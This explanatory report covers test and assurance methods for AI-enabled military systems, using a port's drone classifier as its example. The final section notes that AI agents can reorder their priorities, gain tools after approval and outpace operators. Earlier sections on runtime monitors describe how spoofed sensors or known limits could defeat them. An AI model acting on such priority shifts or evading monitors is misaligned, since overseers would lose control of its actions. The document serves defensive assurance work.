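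Even an unchanged classifier may become less accurate as conditions change, for instance when the other side starts using a new drone. Engineers call this drift and look for it by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data. To do that, they need recording equipment that the mission may not require.

### Choosing which conditions to test

The two DoD guidebooks, published in February and September 2025, are mainly about getting more information from each trial. They are advice for developmental testers, who test a system while it is still being built. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of the same kinds of system.

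The most direct way to reduce testing is to narrow the operating envelope. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes task-based certification, under which a system is approved for limited tasks and then for more as evidence builds up, much like a trainee pilot. The port's classifier might start with daylight, clear weather and aircraft within five kilometres. Starting narrow is good practice, but it gives the port no evidence for the remaining conditions, and a separate claim for each condition requires many trials. Three levels of light and four kinds of weather make 12 combinations, and showing 99 per cent accuracy at 90 per cent confidence in each takes 12 × 230 = 2,760 trials.

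Testers can cover combinations of conditions with far fewer tests if they only want to find faults. For example, ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, a decoy and a weak data link, have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. These six tests will expose any fault that always appears when two particular settings coincide. They can miss a fault that needs rain, darkness and a decoy together. They also can't measure how often an intermittent fault occurs, since a given pair may appear only once.

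The Department of Defense is wary of relying on standard experimental designs to test learned models. These designs assume that results change smoothly between tested points, so they tend to make a learned model seem more predictable than it is. DoD advises placing test points more densely and over a wider area, and measuring average and worst-case performance separately. It also notes that testers may be unable to reproduce a failure because they can't recreate the original image exactly.

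Testers need to search for worst cases. In an adversarial test, a program or a team plays the enemy and uses each result to choose the next attempt. If the classifier's score for "attack drone" falls from 0.9 to 0.75 as a drone's nose turns towards the camera, the searcher turns it further and then adds glare. In a related technique, testers look for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result, and run the expensive live trials there.

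A search of this kind can find in an afternoon failures that thousands of random trials would miss. However, its results can't be used in the trial-count formula. If a searcher finds 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, the classifier's failure rate at the port isn't 4 per cent, because the searcher was deliberately looking for failures. Finding none doesn't prove the classifier is safe either, since the searcher may have imagined the wrong enemy, a limitation that DoD acknowledges. Most automated searches also need far more attempts than anyone could fly, so they have to be run in a simulator.

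### From simulation to live trials

DoD's autonomy guidebook sets out a sequence of tests, from many cheap ones to a few realistic ones. Developers first test a single component, such as the classifier with its camera, on large batches of cases. They then run the software in a simulation that is faster than real time, where DoD envisages trillions of scenarios. Next, they run it on the computer it will use in service to check that decisions arrive in time. Operators take part using simulated consoles. In a live, virtual and constructive test, a real vehicle moves through real air or water while people in simulators and computer-generated forces act around it. Live trials controlled by the testers come next, followed by operational tests with typical users.

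At the port, the uncrewed aircraft might fly off the coast while a computer inserts 40 simulated drones into its sensor feed. This avoids having to buy 40 drones and fly them over a harbour, but it tests the classifier only on drones as the programmers modelled them.

Testers use the results of each stage to choose what to test next. They drop conditions in which the software always succeeds or always fails, since more trials there would add little information, and use the realistic trials for conditions where the outcome is uncertain. If a live result contradicts the simulation, they find the fault in the simulation, fix it and rerun the earlier batch.

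All this depends on whether the simulation is accurate, and checking that requires its own test programme. The evaluators first state what they will use the simulation for and how large an error they can tolerate. They verify that the code does what its designers intended. Then they run live trials, record the conditions, replay them in the simulator and compare the results.

The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. Suppose that in live trials the aircraft detects drones at an average of 4.8 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and that the simulator gives 4.9 kilometres with a standard deviation of 0.2. The averages are close, but if the distances follow a normal distribution, the real aircraft detects about 2 per cent of drones only after they come within 3 kilometres, while the simulated one almost never detects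 one that late. A crew planning from the simulator would believe it always had time to respond. Evaluators also look for patterns in the errors, such as a gap between simulator and reality that widens as the sun gets lower.

Learned software makes a simulation harder to validate because it may react to details that people don't notice. A simulated image of the sea can look right to an engineer but lack a texture that the classifier uses. The Department of Defense therefore recommends using the system's actual software in the simulation, and identifies timing and random variation as other common sources of error. It also acknowledges that the available methods cannot validate a simulation when there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Testers often want simulations for these conditions, such as a large and complex attack.

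The trial-count formula shows how many live trials this requires. Suppose the classifier completes a million simulated encounters without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million. Its real-world failure rate is at most that figure plus the mismatch rate, which is the rate of encounters in which the simulated run succeeds and the real one fails. Only live trials can measure the mismatch rate. If the testers fly 60 matched encounters and see no mismatch, the rate could still be as high as 4.9 per cent. To bring it below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, they would need 2,995 matched live trials without a mismatch, the same number as before.

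Simulation can reduce the number of live trials if evaluators agree beforehand how much weight to give it. DoD's autonomy guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new data. If the evaluators treat the simulation as equivalent to 200 live successes, about 30 actual live successes would meet the requirement of 230. Somebody has to justify the figure of 200, which is difficult for conditions in which nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

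### Combat aircraft as a test case

DARPA, the US defence research agency, took learned software from simulation to a real fighter in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In August 2020 eight teams competed in a simulated dogfighting contest, and the winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid human pilots to make in training. The result was strong evidence of the program's skill in that simulator, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in real air combat.

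The next stage used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Department of Defense lists it as a surrogate, a stand-in for testing software before the intended aircraft is ready. Learned agents began flying the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022. The programme's manager reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results, as he had expected.

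In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a closing speed of about 1,900 kilometres per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off. DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights, but did not say who won. By then the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

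DARPA's purpose was to learn how to develop and test such agents safely, and the programme did that, but it didn't demonstrate that they were reliable. Even if all 21 flights had succeeded on one unchanged version of the software, they would have shown a reliability of only 90 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The software changed constantly, which made the programme productive but means that even that figure is too high. Each flight contained several engagements, but these weren't independent tests, because they had the same aircraft, flying conditions and software version.

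Later flights have covered a wider range of tasks. In May and June 2025 an agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter on three flights and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The engagements were beyond visual range, where an agent has to work from radar tracks. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft. The US Air Force's two prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft first flew in August and October 2025, with no safety pilot aboard. In December 2025 Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28, working with two crewed aircraft, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in Australia.

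These flights show that the software can run on different aircraft, and that an uncrewed aircraft can take part in an attack from detection to missile launch. The public announcements described milestones but didn't give the number of attempts or define failure. One successful missile shot alone shows a reliability of at least 10 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The developers no doubt have far more data than they publish, but outsiders can't use it to check their claims.

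### What better test practice can save

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, contains eight recommendations for how DoD should develop and test AI and autonomous systems. The table shows how each relates to the trial-count problem.

| CNAS recommendation | Likely effect on trials |
|---|---|
| Agree on the characteristics that make a system hard to assure | Testers learn early which programmes need a large trial budget |
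| Require contractors to share how they designed the system and where it uses AI | Testers find "hidden AI" and can see which parts an update affects |
| Place operators with developers early | Teams find faults before the formal count begins |
| Make the system explainable to operators from the start | Testers can more easily see why a trial failed |
| Turn principles for responsible AI into measurable criteria | Testers know what counts as a failure |
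| Supply common, validated simulation tools | Programmes avoid building and checking the same tools twice |
| Keep testers, operators and developers revising the measures together | Trials stay relevant as the mission changes |
| Adapt safety rules for tests to systems with no crew | Testers can run live trials faster and at lower cost |

None of these changes the number of trials the formula gives, which depends only on the reliability and confidence required. Several would make that number easier to reach, the last most directly. If safety rules written for crewed aircraft limit a team to two live trials a day, 2,995 trials take more than four years of daily testing. At ten a day, they take 300 days. The time savings would be smaller for a system that carries live weapons or flies near people, and CNAS itself notes that large uncrewed systems still pose financial and operational risks when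 they fail.

Early work with operators should reduce how often a team has to start again. A fault that a sergeant notices in a prototype delays the team by a few days, whereas the same fault found at trial 2,900 can invalidate the whole series. Sharing design details with testers can also prevent restarts. If testers know that an update changed only the map display, they can argue for keeping the classifier's results.

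Common simulation tools save money, and more people will examine a shared model of the sea than one that a single contractor built. But if the shared model leaves out glare, every programme that uses it will have the same gap in its testing. Evaluators also have to validate the tool for each new use, because a simulator that is accurate enough to test a boat's steering may be useless for testing its camera.

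Revising the measures also carries a statistical risk. CNAS is right that a technical score may not track mission success, and that teams should correct a bad measure when they find one. But if they change it after seeing the results, they may be tempted to redefine a failure as a success, and the stated confidence would no longer be valid. They can avoid this by revising the measure during development, finalizing it before the formal trials and recording every later change.

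The port's owners can reduce the number of trials more by requiring lower reliability. Showing 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials, compared with 230 for 99 per cent. One error in 20 is far too many if the classifier sets a track's identity to "hostile" by itself, but the owners might well accept it if the classifier only suggests where to point a second camera.

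## Mathematical proof and runtime safety limits

Trials only sample a learned component's behaviour, and the number needed rises steeply with the reliability required. Neural-network verification instead proves that, for every input in a stated region, tested or not, the network's output stays in another stated region. A network without such a proof can be paired with a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked program that overrides the network in service at a set limit.

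### Bounding a network's output

A neural network is made of many small units, which typically multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest value inside the brackets is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. This calculation covers every possible pair of a and b in those ranges, while even a million tests would cover only the pairs tried.

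Bound propagation repeats the calculation layer by layer until it reaches the network's output. If it uses plain ranges, they soon become too wide. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(a + b), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts this value from the first unit's output. The two ranges alone give a difference between −0.4 and 0.6. But both units receive the same a and b, so the difference is a − 2b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4. A tool that used only ranges could not prove that the result stays above −0.3, although it does. Better tools therefore carry formulas in a and b through the network.

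ReLU bends at zero, so if the input to a later unit, such as ReLU(a − 2b), can be negative or positive, no single straight line describes the output. The tool can enclose the bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds. It can also use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case for each side of zero and bounds each case separately. Splitting gives tighter bounds, but 30 such units can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

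A verification run can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or a timeout. A counterexample is also useful because testers can replay an input that random trials might never have produced.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Its results on five of the sets show how much success depends on the network and the question.

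| Network's task | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Five values describing the two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | From one input value to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every colour value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
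| Recognise objects from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every colour value, by 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 units each. When researchers first studied them, some proofs took days and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

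Whether a proof is possible depends on the type of network as well as its size. The tool handled a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 of 200 problems for transformers almost two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply their inputs together, and the results are hard to enclose tightly between straight lines. The competition's transformers had two or three layers, and their designers had shrunk them on purpose. An AI agent at a headquarters runs on a model with billions of parameters, and these results give no reason to think anyone could prove a useful property of its plans.

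Object detection is closer to what the port needs. The competition used a cut-down version of YOLO, a common detector, on images 52 pixels square. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box in the output still identified the same object after small changes to the image.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy. On a standard set of small colour images, one such network classified 83.5 per cent correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the answer was correct and there was also a proof that small changes to the image wouldn't alter it. For changes four times as large, the equivalent network's figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A port might well prefer a more accurate classifier without such proofs.

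The proof tools also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues marked at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best reported 123. That may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The designers of the transformer set had also removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool itself.

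Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds at every step and may round differently from the laboratory's computer. If the proof shows that an output is only just within its limit, the output on the aircraft may fall outside it. Engineers can require a margin larger than the rounding error. They also need a new proof if they compress the network to fit the aircraft's computer.

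### A proof of the wrong label

Suppose a tool proves that a port's image classifier will label a particular image "attack drone" even if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 1/255 of the full range. The proof rules out some ways of fooling the classifier with faint noise, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. If the image shows a rescue helicopter, the classifier will mislabel it as an attack drone under all of those changes.

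The proof also covers only very small changes. When the helicopter turns by a few degrees, many pixels change by far more than 1/255. In the moving-camera problems, the proofs cover movements such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the shaking of an aircraft's camera.

Whether the port may lawfully fire a missile at the object depends on who is flying it, what they are doing and who else the missile might hurt. A proof about ranges of pixel values covers none of these questions, so it cannot replace a legal review. To prove that a target is lawful, somebody would first have to write "lawful target" as a set of inequalities between inputs and outputs. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, calls the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification, and its examples are much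 simpler than the law of war.

### A monitor and its backup

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument that proof before deployment is intractable for complex, highly automated systems, so some checking has to happen while the system runs. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces back about 20 years, before the current wave of machine learning.

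Suppose the port's owners also fly a small multirotor drone around the harbour, and it must stay out of the civil air corridor. A learned controller proposes a command, such as "continue north at 20 metres per second". A monitor uses the drone's position and speed to calculate whether the command would leave enough room to stop before the corridor. A switching rule passes the command on if there is enough room, and otherwise hands control to a backup controller, which brakes and hovers. The backup flies worse than the learned controller, but it is simple enough for engineers to check exhaustively.

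Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its academic partners, stress that the monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller every week without repeating the proof about the corridor, whereas they would have to restart a series of statistical trials. The tutorial also warns that a monitor adds to confidence in the main controller and doesn't replace it. If the monitor has to stop a drone every 30 seconds, the drone is safe but can't do its job.

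### The safe-set condition

A state here means the drone's position and speed together. The allowed states are those outside the corridor. It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the drone is in an allowed state, because a drone one metre from the corridor at full speed is about to cross it whatever anyone does. The monitor has to keep the drone in a smaller safe set, S, which satisfies this condition while the backup is in control:

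if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and every state in the safe set S is allowed. The backup can therefore keep the drone out of the corridor indefinitely from any state in S.

For a drone flying straight at the corridor, the condition becomes a minimum distance. With speed v, a delay τ before the brakes take effect and braking b, the drone needs

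d ≥ vτ + v² / (2b)

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop, so the override has to act 60 metres before the limit. A drone 59 metres away is still outside the corridor, but it will stop one metre inside even if the override acts immediately. At 30 metres per second the stopping distance is 127.5 metres, more than double, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

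The monitor must also allow for the distance the drone travels between checks. If it checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must act at any check where the drone is less than 62 metres away.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figures in the formula. If a strong tailwind halves the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 110 metres to stop, and an override at 60 metres would let it run 50 metres into the corridor. Designers can base the formula on the weakest braking they expect, but then the drone loses 50 metres of usable airspace even on calm days.

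Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so their backup manoeuvre may have to end in a safe holding circle. The set of safe states often has no simple formula. In that case, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state the next command would lead to, and accepts the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that with such checks even the backup can be an unverified program. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last safe one. In their case study, simulated groups of F-16s never collided, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

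A monitor can also adjust the learned controller's command instead of switching fully to the backup. It searches for the closest command that keeps the drone in the safe set. The drone might then slide along the edge of the corridor instead of stopping. This interferes less with the mission but takes more computing and gives engineers more software to check.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

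The best-known military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would come within a buffer of the ground, the software carries out the manoeuvre.

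In May 2016 a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt it, reduce its buffers for low flying or switch it off.

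To decide how late an automatic pull-up system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers set it to act 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up could still prevent a crash. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the override wouldn't interfere. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

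Auto GCAS is good evidence that an automatic override can work in a combat aircraft. But it monitors trained pilots, who very rarely fly at the ground. A learned controller that gets better results near a limit may approach it constantly, and each approach is another chance for a monitor error to let the controller cross the limit.

For uncrewed aircraft, the standards body ASTM International has published F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as its first standard for using runtime monitors. Under it, developers may be able to certify a controller that they can't verify by traditional methods, because certification depends mostly on the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. A later edition also allows designs that adjust a command instead of switching to a backup.

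The standard also allows for several backups, which can conflict. Suppose a drone is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might pull up and cross the boundary. A single program that considers both dangers together might avoid both, but it costs more and is harder to verify. Somebody has to decide their priority before the flight.

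### Which limits suit a monitor

The method works when engineers can measure the relevant quantity, write the limit as a number and name an action that keeps the system within it. A geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must not cross, meets these conditions, as does a minimum separation between aircraft. A rule that two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart needs only their positions and speeds, and an agreed way to turn away.

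Weapon-release interlocks fit well too. The port's software could block a launch unless an officer has approved that specific track within the last 30 seconds, the launcher is pointing into a permitted sector and no friendly aircraft is reporting a position near the missile's path. The backup action is not to fire. After launch, there is no backup unless the crew can destroy the missile in flight.

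To override a classifier that has mislabelled a helicopter, a runtime monitor would need its own reliable way to identify helicopters. If a simple, verified program could do that, the port would use it instead of the classifier. Chance and colleagues list this need for a source of correct answers among the unresolved problems of checking systems as they run. A monitor can still catch some contradictions, such as an object labelled "attack drone" that answers the coded radio query correctly.

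It is even harder to prove or enforce compliance with proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No instrument measures military advantage, and reasonable commanders may disagree about what is excessive. Programmers could set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties, but a figure acceptable for one target would be excessive for another. An interlock can confirm only that an officer recorded a judgement, not whether it was sound.

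### False overrides and unsafe backups

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly triggers the backup, the drone will brake for no reason about once every three hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most random errors but would add 0.2 seconds of delay, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second. The rule would do little against a lasting error, such as a wrong map.

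People tolerate few false overrides when each one interrupts something important. One pilot in the Auto GCAS studies thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to turn off its monitor, but its owners can widen the limits until the monitor almost never acts.

In combat, the backup itself may be dangerous. A drone that stops and hovers is an easy target, and an aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may rise into view of enemy radar. Stopping was hazardous for the Navy's drone boats even in an exercise. An interlock that blocks every launch when a data link fails also leaves the port open to attack.

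An enemy who knows the limits could also exploit them. If a patrol drone always turns away from anything within 30 metres, a cheap drone could force it off its route. Some monitors keep the backup in control until a person resets them. This is sensible on a test range, but it could strand a vehicle if the enemy is jamming its radio link. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as safe for each phase of a mission, and test the backup both under attack and in normal conditions.

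### A shared faulty sensor

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which the complex and simple controllers receive the same sensor data, which exposes both to the same fault. Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals that make the drone appear 200 metres south of its true position. The learned controller flies north, the monitor calculates a comfortable margin, and the drone enters the corridor without any override. The proof of the 60-metre rule is still correct, but the monitor has applied the rule to a false position.

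Auto GCAS checks for this kind of fault because an error in the navigation system could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Simple checks include confirming that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. When a check fails, the system withholds its manoeuvre, which prevents a harmful override but leaves the aircraft unprotected while its instruments are unreliable.

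A second sensor helps most when it works on a different principle from the first. *GURU* (2026), a paper that applies the Simplex pattern to groups of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main worry there is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. The port's drone could compare its satellite position with one from a ground radar, or with an estimate from its own motion sensors.

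Suppose each of two sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one hour in a million. But an enemy will look for ways to disable both at once, such as jamming. If one failure in ten has a shared cause like this, both fail in about one hour in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

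## Assurance cases for systems that change, including AI agents

By this stage the port's owners have trial results for the classifier, a proof about a drone's stopping distance and tests of the messages that connect the classifier and drone to the 1994 command post. Someone must now decide whether this evidence justifies running the system. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It also helps the owners identify which evidence no longer applies when something changes.

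*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts every case from the same top-level claim that, when used within its stated limits, the system will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The team came from DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Developers break the claim into sub-claims about their particular system and collect evidence for each. Because no system is free of risk, someone must also define which risks are unacceptable.

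### A case for the port's classifier

Suppose the port's owners claim that in daylight and clear weather, for aircraft within five kilometres, the classifier helps the identification officer recognise attack drones without an unacceptable risk to harmless aircraft. They consider the risk unacceptable if the classifier wrongly marks more than one in 1,000 harmless aircraft as hostile. Their case has five sub-claims.

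| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels at most 1 per cent of harmless aircraft "attack drone" | 230 encounters without a false label | All the flights took place in summer |
| It misses at most 5 per cent of attack drones | 45 encounters without a miss | An enemy may choose an approach nobody tried |
| The label reaches the officer in time and on the right track | Known aircraft, followed from camera to screen | Nobody has tried a crowded network |
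| The officer rejects at least nine in ten false labels | Exercises with planted errors | Crews on exercise expect errors |
| The battery cannot fire until the officer approves that track | Exhaustive tests of the launch interlock | The interlock can't judge whether the approval was sound |

The argument combines these. If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of harmless aircraft and the officer lets through a tenth of those errors, the combined rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000, which just meets the limit. But this calculation assumes that the officer catches errors equally well in all conditions. If the officer checks the label against the same hazy picture that misled the classifier, he or she may catch only half the errors, and the rate rises to one in 200. The exercise results would still be accurate for the conditions the crews trained in, but the top-level claim would be false.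 The owners can strengthen the argument by having the officer rely on the coded radio query and the flight plan, because haze affects neither.

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases. Developers first write down the claims, the evidence that would support them and the procedure for reviewing it. They then test, fix problems and test again until stakeholders accept the case. In the last phase, they keep the case valid for as long as the system is in service.

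A single assurance case can also expose problems that separate specialist reviews miss. In an example from the framework, security testers look for ordinary software flaws but don't test the system with altered images. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. Both reviews end in approval without anyone examining how the security weakness could affect safety.

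The framework leaves the hardest decisions open: minimum performance, test method and division of responsibility. Developers write the criteria that others use to express their confidence. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant people are confident and have accepted the case, so a weak argument could pass if the reviewer is lenient. Kapusta and colleagues expect the process to speed up fielding, but they don't report applying it to a real programme, and they acknowledge that practical use needs more detail.

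### When evidence expires

The claim covers the system's whole life, but each test was run on a particular version on a particular day. Kapusta and colleagues therefore call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The system's owners know when they retrain the classifier, but they may not notice when an enemy changes tactics, because that won't appear in any change log.

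| Change | Test again | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | False labels, misses, proofs about the network | Launch interlock, format of messages |
| New camera | False labels, misses, time stamps, match between simulator and reality | Launch interlock, radio and flight-plan checks |
| New gateway on the network | Delay, track numbers, lost replies, security | Accuracy on recorded images |
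| New enemy drone or tactic | Misses, and the limits of the operating envelope | False labels on harmless aircraft, launch interlock |
| Vendor's update to a language model | Everything an agent decides, over repeated runs | Limits that separate software enforces |

The right-hand column holds only if the parts are separate. A retrained classifier, for example, may be larger and slower, which would also invalidate the delay tests. Owners can spot this only if they recorded the software version, equipment and assumptions behind each piece of evidence when they collected it.

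### Deciding what to carry over

Engineers usually begin with a regression test, in which they run stored test cases on the new version and compare the results with the old version's. The new version can make fewer errors in total and still fail cases that the old one got right. Suppose the old classifier got 50 of 5,000 stored encounters wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, including 25 that the old one got right. If ten of those 25 involve rescue helicopters, the port may prefer to keep the old version.

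The same comparison can save live trials, because a new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of newly introduced errors:

P(new version wrong) ≤ P(old version wrong) + P(new version wrong where old version was right)

The 230 trials showed, with 90 per cent confidence, that the old classifier's rate of false labels is no more than 1 per cent. If the engineers now run both versions on 2,995 recordings of harmless aircraft and find none that the new version mislabels but the old one labels correctly, the trial-count formula puts the rate of newly introduced errors below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The new version's rate of false labels would therefore be at most 1.1 per cent, with at least 85 per cent confidence, because the first estimate had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the second 5 per cent.

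Replaying recordings is much cheaper than flying, but the recordings have to come from the same camera and the same mix of conditions as the trials. They are useless for this purpose if the developers trained the new version on them.

Staged release limits the damage from problems that the recordings miss. The port could first run the new classifier alongside the old one without showing the new labels to the crew, then give it to one watch, and then to everyone. Army Cyber Command is taking a similar approach with AI agents that help to operate, defend and attack networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), people check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and decide which tasks the agents could do unsupervised. For now, a human remains in the loop for all of the agents' work. Each stage produces evidence only about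 the conditions that arise during it, so a quiet month provides little evidence of how the agents would perform under heavy attack.

Once the system is in service, monitoring can also miss gradual change. Suppose a monitor compares each week's accuracy with the previous week's and raises an alarm if accuracy has dropped by one percentage point. If accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week, the alarm never sounds, though after 25 weeks the classifier is five points worse. If the monitor compared accuracy with the original test results instead, it would raise the alarm in the fifth week. Richard and colleagues warn of this problem with monitors that update their own baseline, and recommend keeping a fixed reference as well. One option is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically run it on a sample of live inputs.

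Logs and monitors miss some changes, so evidence also needs an expiry date. The port's owners might let the evidence about missed drones lapse after 90 days, because the enemy could bring in a new drone model within that time. They also need to name the person responsible for renewing the evidence and decide what happens if nobody does. For example, the command post could stop turning scores into "suspect" labels until new trials are complete.

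Owners can approve some changes in advance, an idea Richard and colleagues take from American medical device regulation. The port might permit retraining on new pictures of the five aircraft types the classifier already recognizes, provided the regression test shows no new errors, but require a new assurance case before anyone adds a sixth type. Such arrangements are harder to apply to vendor updates, especially since DoD wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release.

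### Why agents are harder to test

Recordings work for testing the classifier because its label doesn't affect what the camera captures. An AI agent, however, chooses what to look at next. If an updated agent queries a radar that the old version ignored, the recording won't contain the radar's response.

Richard and colleagues looked for other assumptions in ordinary test methods that don't hold for agents. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices, each described in enough detail to show what testers examine, when and by what criterion. From these practices they identified eight assumptions about the system under test.

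They compared these eight assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent may keep memories between sessions, change its priorities without being told to, gain new tools and connections, take actions that nobody listed in advance and choose its own sources. Its behaviour also varies more as each step builds on the last, and it may delegate work to other agents. In their analysis, these properties weaken all eight assumptions.

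| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | It puts together new actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to query |
| The set of connections is fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Early variation and stored memories affect later steps |
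| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | It can reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form text that nobody specified |
| An operator can step in when necessary | Fast, changing and delegated work is hard to follow |

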